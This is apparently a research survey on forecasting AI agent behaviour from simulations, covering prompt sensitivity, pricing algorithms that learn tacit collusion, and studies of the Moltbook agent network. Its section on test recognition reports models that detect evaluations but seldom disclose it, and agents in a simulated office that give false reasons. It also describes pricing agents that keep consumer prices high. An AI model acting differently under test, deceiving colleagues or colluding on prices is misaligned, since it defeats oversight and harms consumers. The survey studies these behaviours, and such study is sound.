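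The verdicts need some adjustment when the simulated agents represent AI agents instead of people. If a change in a persona's layout, such as the use of bullet points, changes the result of a human simulation, the result is an artefact, because people have no such layout. A deployed AI agent's prompt does have a layout, and the agent's sensitivity to it is a real property. A forecaster should then reproduce the layout, and a designer might want to make the agents less sensitive to it.

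An audit also covers only the variations that someone tested. Ten settings with two options each make 1,024 combinations, and running each 30 times would take more than 30,000 runs. Researchers usually vary one setting at a time, as Ye and colleagues did, which can miss settings that matter only in combination.

A conclusion can hold in every tested version of a simulation and still be false. For example, if the agents can't communicate in any of the versions, all of them may produce the same wrong result for agents that can. An audit can identify fragile conclusions, but showing that a conclusion is accurate requires comparing it with the real system.

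### Toy dilemmas as evidence about advanced agents

Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that another prisoner's dilemma study would help much. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she gives four reasons for thinking that cooperation in such games is weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

First, the games are too simple to generalise from, but in a complicated scenario it is hard to tell whether agents cooperate because they are cooperative or because they reason well. Second, the agents' behaviour depends heavily on how the prompt describes the game, and their training data probably include discussions of famous games. Third, the agents she wrote about were not very good at pursuing goals. Such an agent may cooperate because it missed a chance to exploit someone, and a more capable successor might notice that chance. Fourth,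 the agents may realise they are being tested.

The results for GPT-5.2 strongly support the second reason. Researchers can partly avoid the problem of familiar games by disguising them. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, the agents chose between "green" and "brown" instead of cooperating and defecting. But disguising a game also changes its wording, which may affect behaviour in other ways.

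Tilli would study properties of agents instead of whole scenarios. These properties include whether an agent keeps its commitments when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, how well it predicts what others will do, whether it is spiteful, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers would measure how far an agent has each property, and separately study how that property affects groups. They could test one property with many different tasks, so the result would depend less on any one description. Some of these tasks would also be harder to recognise as tests.

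This would give forecasters better information about the agents, but they would still have to work out what a group of them will do. The prisoner's dilemma results show why this is difficult, since a model's sensitivity against fixed programs was a poor predictor of its sensitivity in pairs. Tilli's later workshop paper, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, addresses part of the problem by including interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents. Measuring these requires putting agents together, so the two approaches are more alike than they seem.

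Tilli would still use simulation to test predictions. If researchers believe that agents with certain properties will share a resource without exhausting it, they can simulate a group of these agents and see whether they do. This is stricter than running a scenario and judging the agents by whatever happens, because the prediction can fail. She acknowledges that her approach could be sensitive to how researchers define the properties, and that overlooking an important one might undermine earlier results.

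The main defense of large simulations is that nobody can know in advance which results will carry over to the real world. Researchers have to learn this by trial and error, and starting with current agents will better prepare them for more capable ones. Experiments should become more informative as they grow larger and more realistic. But the real world will also become more complicated as companies release more agents, so the gap between experiments and the real world may not shrink, and some assumptions may remain impossible to test.

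Researchers learn from trial and error only if they compare the simulation with what happens later. Reid and colleagues describe a sequence that would allow this: simplified simulations, realistic but isolated tests, a small pilot, and then full deployment with monitoring. If a pilot contradicts the simulation, the organisation should find out why before going further. Over several products, it would also learn which of its simulations had forecast well. Tilli's objections are a good reason not to treat cooperation in a toy game as a forecast, but they aren't a reason to avoid making a forecast from a simulation and then checking it.

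### Agents that recognise a test

Tilli's fourth objection applies even when the tester has copied every setting correctly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses the term evaluation awareness for when a model's reasoning or answers depend on cues that it is being evaluated. Even with the same model and instructions as in deployment, a test can differ in ways the model can detect, so the measured response function may not be the one that applies in deployment.

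Models can be good at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that one Anthropic model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has detected a test. In another case, a leading model's output mentioned possible testing so often that an outside evaluator considered its own tests unreliable and declined to issue an assessment of the model.

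Suppose an agent cooperates 98 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 80 per cent of the time otherwise, and recognises 80 per cent of tests. A tester would measure

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.80 ≈ 0.94.

If the agent never mistakes real use for a test, it will cooperate only 80 per cent of the time after release. This error is systematic, so more test runs or a larger population would not average it out.

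A test can reveal bad behaviour even when agents often suspect they are being tested. In the simulated office that Taraz et al. built, agents often voiced this suspicion. Of the 135 agents that ran on open-weight models and tried to avoid the colleague, 107 still gave false or misleading reasons. These totals don't show whether the agents that voiced suspicion deceived others more or less often than the rest.

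Making a test more realistic may stop agents from recognising it, but too much realism is unsafe. The most convincing test would give agents access to the real internet and let their actions have real consequences, which would expose people to the harm the test is meant to prevent. A small, closely supervised pilot is a compromise, although the supervision may itself change how the agents behave. Unobtrusive monitoring after release avoids this problem, and comparing the agents' behaviour with the test results can show how large the error was, but this information comes too late to inform the decision to release them.

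## Pricing algorithms that learn from each other

The prisoner's dilemma agents behaved differently when their prompts changed, but playing the games didn't change the underlying language model. A forecaster could at least try to measure such an agent's behaviour and use the result as an input. When agents keep learning from one another, the simulation produces part of their behaviour, so the forecaster can't supply all of it at the start.

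Economists have studied this problem most closely with pricing algorithms, which set a seller's prices and adjust them according to the profits they bring. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Competition authorities worry that the algorithms could learn to keep prices high together without any agreement or communication, and competition law typically targets only explicit agreements.

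### Two sellers and a table of values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers, whose similar products each cost 1 to make. In every period, both sellers chose one of 15 prices at the same time. When both charged the competitive price of about 1.47, neither could earn more in that period by changing only its own price, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price, which would maximise their joint profit, was about 1.92.

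Both sellers used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions pay. The program keeps a table with a row for every state it can be in and a column for every action. The state here is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a value, Q(s,a), which estimates the total future profit from charging price a in state s. After each period, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

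new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′,a′)].

Here π is the profit the seller has just earned, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value in the row for that state. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, makes profit in the next period count slightly less than profit now. The learning rate α, set at 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far one new result moves the estimate.

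Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the best value in the next row is 5.20. The term in square brackets is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, and the cell becomes 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24 ≈ 5.04.

A program that always charged the price with the highest value would never find out about most of the others. Each seller therefore picked a price at random with probability

ε = e^(−βt),

where t is the number of periods so far and β, the rate at which exploration fades, was 0.000004 in the main experiment. The sellers were still choosing at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2 per cent of the time after a million.

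### High prices and price wars

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Across 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, the average profit gain was 85 per cent. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's. When both sellers settled on the same price, 1.78 was a common choice. The profit gain was still 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

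The team considered a session finished when neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. With settings in the middle of the range they tried, sessions took about 850,000 periods on average. Two sellers that changed prices every five minutes would need eight years to finish, although their profits would start rising well before that.

To find out what kept prices high, the team forced one seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller then cut its price too, typically from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller that made the first cut lost more in this price war than it had gained from the cut. When the team made the programs give future profits much less weight, which weakened the threat of a price war, the profit gain fell to 16 per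 cent. The team concluded that the programs had learned to collude by punishing price cuts.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this explanation. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in a similar way and reproduced the price wars, then switched off learning and examined the finished tables. Forcing a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level started much the same price war as forcing it to cut its price. In 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same place from any of the 225 states. Calvano and colleagues had found this in 92 per cent of their sessions and interpreted it as sellers restarting their cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret it as a mechanical return that would follow any disturbance.

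They also calculated the most profitable plan a seller could follow against its partner's finished table. Cutting the price for one period lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Prices stayed high because neither program had discovered this more profitable plan. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the average gain was 10.4 per cent.

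Calvano and colleagues have some evidence against a purely mechanical return. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them, which makes sense as a punishment. But even if the price wars deter simple price cuts, they do not deter a seller that plans ahead. The disagreement matters to a forecaster because a seller that has learned a general strategy of punishment should use it in other markets, whereas a habit that two sellers developed together may disappear when one leaves.

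### What happens with a new rival

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of sellers separately and then swapped their partners. The new partners had trained with the same program in the same kind of market, and differed only in the random choices made during training. With learning switched off, the sellers' profits fell to about the competitive level.

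Other researchers have found similar drops, as the table shows. The measures differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Measure | With the training partner | With a new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Profit gain, with learning still on | 85% | about 20% at first |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Profit gain | 70–87% | about 0% |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Price, where 0% is competitive and 100% is monopoly | 67% | 13% |

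Even sellers from pairs that had settled on the same price failed to coordinate when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with each other. Their tables gave the same action at that price but different actions in other states, which the new pairs soon reached. Recording only the prices a pair charged after settling would have provided no data on those states.

When Eschenbaum and colleagues also changed the rival's production costs, the sellers lost an average of 72 per cent of their profit gain. But sellers that could see only their own last price, and not their rival's, learned a simpler pattern that often kept prices high equally well with new partners. What an agent can observe is therefore an important input, because it can determine whether behaviour measured in one population will carry over to another.

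High prices can also return if the sellers keep learning. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, newly paired sellers adapted in less than a tenth of the original training time, although their profits ended up somewhat lower. Adapting still took tens of thousands of periods, and 40,000 periods would last about four and a half months at one price change every five minutes. A forecast that used the fixed tables might be roughly right for the first few days but badly wrong by the end of the year.

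### What the algorithm learns from

The Q-learning sellers learned only about the price they had just charged. Suppose seller A charges 7 and seller B charges 8. Seller A observes its profit at 7, but with some information about its customers, it could also calculate what it would have earned at 6 or 9. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compared programs that make this calculation with programs that don't.

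The market had two sellers with identical products, each costing 2 to make. Buyers chose the cheaper product and would pay up to 10. The competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13, depending on which of two equilibria the sellers reached. In the basic version, the sellers cared only about the current period and did not remember past prices, so they could not have sustained collusion through punishment.

The table shows the final prices in this version and in a second one, where the sellers gave weight to future profits and could respond to the last period's prices. The second version also allowed fewer prices, and its highest competitive price was 2.51.

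| What a seller learns from | Final price, only current profit counts | Median final price, future profit counts |
|---|---|---|
| The price it charged | 8.34 (median) | 10.00 |
| The price it charged, plus the rule that a higher price never sells more | 2.03 to 3.84 (range) | 7.50 |
| Every price it could have charged | 2.13 in all 100 runs | 6.25 |

Sellers that learned only from the price they charged ended up with high prices because of how they explored. Each seller kept a table with a value for every price, and all the values started above any profit it could make. Each time a seller tried a price, that price's value fell, until the seller switched to another. Eventually both happened to charge the same high price and earned more than the lowered values of the other prices. Both then kept charging it, so neither discovered that a slightly lower price would have won all the customers.

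Random experiments reduced this problem but did not remove it. Even with the most experimentation Asker and colleagues tried, the median price was 4.15, about twice the competitive level. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports other work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

Knowing what kind of learning a seller uses can matter far more than knowing its exact settings. In the basic version of this market, the information used for learning made the difference between a competitive price and something close to a monopoly price, yet a modeller might easily treat it as a technical detail. By contrast, when Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of the learning rate and the exploration rate, the profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent.

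The number of available prices may also matter. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 and kept the training time fixed, average prices fell from 64 to 23 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues found a weaker effect, with a profit gain that was still 70 per cent with 100 prices, but they measured profits instead of prices and let training continue until behaviour was stable.

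### Sellers that run on language models

Q-learning starts with no information about markets, which is one reason it takes so long. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about prices and competition. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions could substantially alter those prices, so a forecaster would need the exact prompts, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

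Language models can limit competition in ways other than raising prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models sold several products and remembered past results. Without communicating, the firms divided the market so that each specialised in different products. The paper also cites research in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement between them.

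Language-model sellers don't need years of practice in the market, which removes one objection to treating simulated collusion as a practical risk. Their learning rule is also harder to specify. A Q-learning seller changes according to a single equation, while a language-model seller may change because of what it writes in its notes, because its operator edits the prompt, or because the company that supplies the model replaces the model.

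### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where AI pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) compared stations' profit margins before and after they adopted the software.

No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the team inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, which could make a simple comparison misleading. To help isolate the software's effect, the team used adoption decisions made at the headquarters of petrol brands.

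According to the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors would probably have benefited too. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. Assad and colleagues estimated in a working paper that margins rose by 28 per cent when both adopted it. Asker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 38 per cent from the same research, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

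Calvano and colleagues released their simulation in 2018 as *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, before the first results from the German petrol stations appeared. It showed that simple programs could learn to keep prices high, and the German evidence later made this seem more plausible outside a simulation. They got the direction of the effect right, but they presented the simulation as a proof of concept and made no forecast for petrol or any other real market.

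The simulation would have been a poor numerical forecast. Raising the price from the competitive level of 1.47 to 1.78 increases the margin on each sale by about two-thirds, more than twice the 28 per cent increase estimated for pairs of petrol stations. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the simulated market did not represent German petrol, but it shows how little one could learn from the simulation about the size of the effect.

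The petrol station data also don't show that the simulation found the right mechanism. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* points out that there is little evidence that real sellers use Q-learning much. In the basic market studied by Asker and colleagues, prices stayed high when both sellers learned only from the prices they charged, but became competitive if either seller also learned from prices it could have charged instead. This difference in learning could also produce higher margins only where both stations had adopted the software, without any punishment for price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites theoretical work in which even simple pricing rules raise prices without explicit coordination. Clark and Ershov, two members of the petrol team, write more cautiously that the software "may have softened competition".

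A regulator needs to know which mechanism produced the price to choose a response, even though drivers pay the same either way. Separating two programs that had developed a joint habit might lower prices for a while, but it would do much less against programs that had each learned to punish price cuts.

### Why a measured response can expire

The usual distinction between explanatory and predictive simulations assumes that the modeller supplies the agents' behaviour. An explanation requires plausible behaviour, and a forecast requires accurate behaviour. Learning undermines this distinction in three ways:

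- A measured response describes one moment. Baumann and Starnini could use fixed response functions because their agents did not learn. A Q-learning seller measured after 100,000 periods would seem to choose prices mostly at random, while the same seller a few million periods later would almost never do so.
- The response depends on which other agents are present. A seller's table contains what it learned from its training partner, so testing it alone or with a stranger may not show how it behaves in its own market.
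- The response changes when someone retrains or replaces the model. Training the same program again with different random choices can produce a seller that charges the same price but reacts differently to a rival. Replacing a language model with a newer one could change much more.

In each case the forecaster needs an explanation of how the behaviour arises. An accurate record of past behaviour is not enough, because the behaviour may have changed by the date of the forecast.

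Economists met a similar problem long before they had learning algorithms. In the 1960s, countries with higher inflation often had lower unemployment, and some economists thought governments could reduce one by accepting more of the other. But once people expected inflation, they took it into account when setting wages and prices, and the relationship broke down. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas generalised this into the Lucas critique, the warning that people may change how they make decisions when policy changes.

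Lucas wanted economists to model what stays the same under a new policy, such as people's preferences, and work out the new behaviour from that. For learning agents, the equivalent is to model their goals, what they can observe and how they learn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply the critique to pricing by treating a seller's partner as its environment, so the rule the seller learned no longer fits when the partner changes.

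Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen if sellers had to switch to a new pricing program every year. A model in which the programs' responses are fixed might predict that high prices would disappear, because programs that have not interacted before coordinate badly. A model in which the programs keep learning might predict that prices would drop but recover within months. The regulator would then have to consider whether sellers should switch more than once a year.

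### When the forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can also change behaviour by itself, as the Imperial team's projection of 510,000 deaths did in Britain. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020 and studied what happens when forecasters repeatedly retrain a model on outcomes that its earlier forecasts influenced.

Suppose pricing algorithms would charge 1.80 if nobody were watching. A regulator publishes a price forecast, f, and sellers expect more scrutiny the further it is above 1.50. They respond by lowering their price to

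price = 1.80 − 0.5 × (f − 1.50).

If the regulator forecasts 1.80, the price is 1.65. If the next forecast is 1.65, the price is 1.725, and after several more rounds the forecast and the price both settle at 1.70. A forecast of 1.70 is correct even though it changes the price, because it already includes that effect.

If sellers reacted three times as strongly (1.5 instead of 0.5), a forecast of 1.80 would produce a price of 1.35. Forecasting 1.35 would then produce 2.025, and the error would keep growing with each update. A correct forecast would still exist, at 1.62, but the regulator would never reach it by using the last observed price as the next forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated updating converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts.

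To forecast accurately in this situation, the regulator needs to know how sellers react to forecasts. That reaction is one more input, and it may change as learning agents gain experience. AI agents that can search the web might read the forecast directly.

### Learning that never settles

Most of the pricing algorithms studied so far eventually stop learning, in many simulations partly because the modeller makes them stop. *Learning to Charge More* proves results for Q-learning sellers with limited experimentation, whose prices lock in once the experimentation ends. Calvano and colleagues found that behaviour stabilised only when random choices had almost disappeared. A real seller may keep experimenting, and its rivals, costs and customers will keep changing.

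Prices sometimes kept changing even when the algorithms' behaviour was stable. In the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, about 24 per cent of sessions ended in a two-period cycle, and another 12 per cent in a longer one. Asker and colleagues put together sellers trained in separate simulations and let them keep learning without random experiments. In every version, at least one seller's prices were still cycling after 10,000 periods.

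Learning can also produce play that is far less regular than a cycle. In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves and had both players use a type of reinforcement learning. Depending on the settings, play reached a single stable outcome, reached one of a huge number of stable outcomes, or became chaotic. Chaos was common when the players' interests conflicted and they were slow to forget old results.

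In a chaotic system, two runs that start almost identically soon become completely different. Measuring the players more accurately would let a forecaster predict their moves slightly further ahead, but each further extension would require a much more accurate measurement. The forecaster could still try to predict averages, or how often large changes occur.

Garrone (2025), in *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design*, proposes a performance measure that does not require a simulation to settle. The modeller averages the outcome over a final stretch of the run, then repeats the run with different random choices to see how much the average varies. For two sellers whose prices alternate between 1.60 and 1.80, the average price is 1.70 whether the run stops at the top or the bottom of the cycle. But if prices are drifting upwards,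 the average depends on when the run ends.

Garrone also distinguishes four kinds of simulation by whether the agents adapt and whether the policy or other system settings do. The examples in this table come from the cases above.

| | Fixed policy or system | Adaptive policy or system |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agents | Agents with measured responses sharing a post | CovidSim, where intensive-care admissions switched restrictions on and off |
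| Adaptive agents | Q-learning sellers in an unchanging market | Learning sellers on a platform that revises its rules in response to their prices |

Fixed agents in a fixed system are the easiest to forecast from measured behaviour. When both the agents and the system adapt, the forecaster has to model two learning processes that affect each other. Garrone provides a way to organise experiments on these cases but does not show how accurately anyone can forecast their results.

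### Measuring the learning rule

Learning can also make a forecast easier. If agents reach the same behaviour from many starting points, errors in measuring how they behave at first will disappear by themselves. The update rule shows when this should happen. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update keeps 90 per cent of the old value, so after n updates the starting value has a weight of

0.9ⁿ.

The weight of a starting value falls to about 0.5 per cent after 50 updates and almost nothing after 100. In the simulations by Asker and colleagues, sellers that learned from every possible price updated every value in every period. All 100 runs reached a price of 2.13 in about 105 periods, although each started with different random values. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the final price exactly without knowing the starting values.

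Sellers that learned only from the price they charged stopped updating the values they assigned to other prices once they settled on one. Those unused values could reflect their starting points indefinitely, which is why different runs ended at different prices. A forecaster who knew the learning rule could expect high prices, but would also need the starting values to predict the exact price in one market. If the sellers experimented at random, the forecaster would need the results of those experiments too.

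The forecaster should measure how agents like these learn at least as carefully as how they behave. This includes what they try to maximise, which results they see, how much they experiment and whether they ever stop experimenting. The forecaster can then simulate the learning process from many starting points and with many partners. If the runs produce similar outcomes, precise measurements of initial behaviour are probably unnecessary. If they don't, the forecaster can give a range of outcomes or watch the real agents until their behaviour begins to settle.

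This is practical for a company that writes its own pricing program. It is much harder for a seller that rents a language model from another company, because part of the learning happens when that company trains the next version. The seller can simulate how the current version will respond to a rival's prices, but not how the next one will, since it hasn't been trained yet.

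## Moltbook, a live population of AI agents

Nearly all the AI agents described so far acted in experiments that researchers could stop, change and rerun. Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026, let thousands of people release their own agents into one public space. It copies Reddit's design, with posts, threaded comments, votes and topic-based communities, but officially admits only AI agents.

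### How the agents run

To join Moltbook, a person installs OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on the person's own computer, and describes the agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent then reads Moltbook's instructions and registers, and the person confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. From then on, the agent regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it step by step. It looks at the feed, may comment on a post, may write one of its own, and stops until the next check. The checks were about four hours apart at first, and 30 minutes apart from 5 February.

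Researchers began collecting the public posts almost at once. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) lists five datasets besides its own, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merges ten datasets. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents change one another, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) looks for signs of human control. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares five communities with the Reddit communities of the same names. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, covering more than eight months.

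| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brach and colleagues | 27 January to 7 February | 232,000 | 2.2 million | 35,000 (posting) |
| Li, Li and Zhou | Launch to 8 February | 290,000 | 1.8 million | 39,000 (posting) |
| Goyal and colleagues | 27 January to 9 February | 74,000 posts and comments | (included in posts) | 5,000 |
| Ning Li | 27 January to 10 February | 227,000 | 447,000 | 56,000 |
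| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 1.0 million | 3.2 million | 148,000 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | 121,000 (posting) |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 27 January to 6 October | 4.2 million | 19.6 million | 185,000 |

These counts are not directly comparable. Ning Li collected every post but only about 12 per cent of the comments. De Marzo and colleagues excluded spam-flooded posts from their analysis, and those posts held about half of their stored comments.

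### What simulations had suggested

Earlier simulations gave some reason to expect a lively society. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 LLM agents in a simulated town, where they formed relationships and organised social events that nobody had programmed. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues showed that agents could settle on shared conventions without central direction, and that a group could develop a bias even when its members had none. AgentSociety, a simulation of 10,000 agents, reproduced polarisation.

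These studies showed what LLM agents can do under conditions that researchers chose, and none was a forecast of Moltbook. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agents in the town and in AgentSociety had cooperative goals, and that Ashery's agents had only two conventions to choose from. The agents in the town also had memories and a social setting designed to encourage interaction.

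None of the Moltbook studies discussed here mentions a forecast recorded before the launch, so we can't check one against what happened on the platform. Moltbook still shows how a live population can differ from a simulated one, and which inputs a forecaster would have needed.

### A crowd that looks human from a distance

Activity on Moltbook resembles activity on human platforms in some respects. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted very large discussions while most attracted little, and that a few communities held most of the posts. Discussions also faded much as they do on Twitter. The percentage by which a discussion grew in half an hour was roughly inversely proportional to the post's age. The pattern was similar for posts from seven months.

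Upvotes were an exception. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, upvotes grew as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so ten times as many comments went with only

10^0.79 ≈ 6.2

times as many upvotes. A general reluctance to vote would not explain this, because it would reduce the votes on small and large discussions alike. De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out downvotes, the timing of votes, the author's standing and controversial content, and they leave the cause open.

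Very simple behaviour can produce patterns like these. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced most of the collective structure of another live population of AI agents using three models in which agents copy what they see, each with one adjustable number. The researchers built the models after the event, so the models offer a candidate explanation, not a forecast. If copying is enough to produce such patterns, finding them on Moltbook is weak evidence that individual agents behave like people.

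The number of active agents was much less stable than the population's patterns. It peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. Li, Li and Zhou, whose data end on 8 February, describe activity as having settled at a high and fairly steady level. A model calibrated to the two weeks their data cover would have greatly overestimated activity in the autumn.

### Whether the agents influence one another

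Feng and colleagues conclude that Moltbook agents respond strongly to social rewards, while Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents barely respond to one another. The two teams used different measures and data from different periods.

Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came after it. Among the agents with the most karma (a running total of approval), the share was about 60 per cent, falling to about 35 per cent near the middle of the ranking. But agents that ignored votes could produce the same result. If the platform was busiest early on and votes were easiest to win then, an agent that posted steadily would tend to have its most upvoted post early and most of its other posts later.

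They also found that 71 per cent of agents wrote posts less like their stated persona after their most popular post than before. This too could have other causes. In the same data, agents in general drifted from their personas during their first week. Also, 57 per cent of posts were automated commands for creating and trading a crypto token, which would resemble few agents' personas. About 60 per cent of these commands appeared on 9 February, the day after Li, Li and Zhou's data end.

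Li, Li and Zhou included controls for such trends in their tests. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure how similar two posts were. In one test, they took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the most and least popular, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. The result was almost the same when they shuffled the votes at random. In another test, they compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on somebody else's post. The agent's writing moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day.

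The tests with controls are better evidence about what agents wrote, but they do not show whether praise made agents post more often, which was Feng and colleagues' first question. They also cover only very active agents, because an agent needed at least 20 posts for the first test and 40 for the second, all within about two weeks of the launch.

Agents can still react to what they read without changing in any lasting way. Feng and colleagues found conflict in 13.7 per cent of comments on hostile posts and 3.6 per cent of comments on other posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that reply links show only an association, because a divisive topic could produce both the hostile post and the hostile comments. It recommends controlled simulations that vary the prompts, models, memory and rules.

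The song experiments are compatible with both findings. Agents in those experiments herded because they saw other agents' choices in the prompt, and this doesn't require influence to last from one session to the next.

### Social form without social function

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that Moltbook has the features of a social network, but that its agents mostly do not use them for the purposes people do. In 91.4 per cent of discussions, the post's author never returned to comment. About 97 per cent of comments received no upvotes. Nearly 98 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile, and the travel community contained no posts about travel.

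The agents also rarely reciprocated comments. When one agent had commented on another's post, the other had commented on a post by the first in only 3.3 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Feng and colleagues put the figure at 2.9 per cent and Ning Li at 1.1 per cent. All three figures are very low even though they come from datasets with different periods and methods, so this is one of the more dependable findings about the platform.

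Other findings depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 85.6 per cent of discussions were flat, meaning that no comment received a reply, while De Marzo and colleagues report only 13.2 per cent. Zerhoudi and colleagues included discussions with a single comment, which are always flat, and their collection method missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues looked only at discussions with at least 25 comments. Even in these larger discussions, the longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep.

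Goyal and colleagues made the most direct comparison with people. They chose five communities that exist on both Moltbook and Reddit, covering consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions, and collected two weeks of posts and comments from each.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of activity (Gini coefficient, where 0 is equal and 1 means one author wrote everything) | 0.84 | 0.47 |
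| Share of content from the most active 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |

Reddit's size explains part of the difference in the last row, but a smaller sample of Reddit's most active users raised its figure only to about 2.4 per cent. The overlap in authors made Moltbook's communities look alike. When Goyal and colleagues kept only the agents that stayed in one community, the communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's. A simulation that gave each community separate authors would therefore have missed one reason the communities resembled one another.

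### The people behind the accounts

In February, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Most of these accounts never posted, so the number of people behind the active agents is less clear. *MoltGraph* (2026) links 2,328 agents to one X account, which belongs to Moltbook's creator. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one X account per agent and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can own many X accounts, and 98.8 per cent of the accounts they examined still had the default picture.

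Shared control can widen the range of likely outcomes even if average behaviour stays the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents that each repost a message with probability 0.5, independent decisions gave an average of 500 reposts, with a typical deviation of about 16. If ten people control 100 agents each, and each person makes all their agents do the same thing, the average is still 500, but the typical deviation rises to about 158.

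Ning Li tried to detect human control from the timing of posts. An agent that simply follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt it at any moment. The measure of irregularity is

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Ning Li treats as autonomous, and 55 per cent scored above 1, which he treats as human-influenced. He also traced six topics that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous agent. References to "my human" probably came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents describe how they had helped their human.

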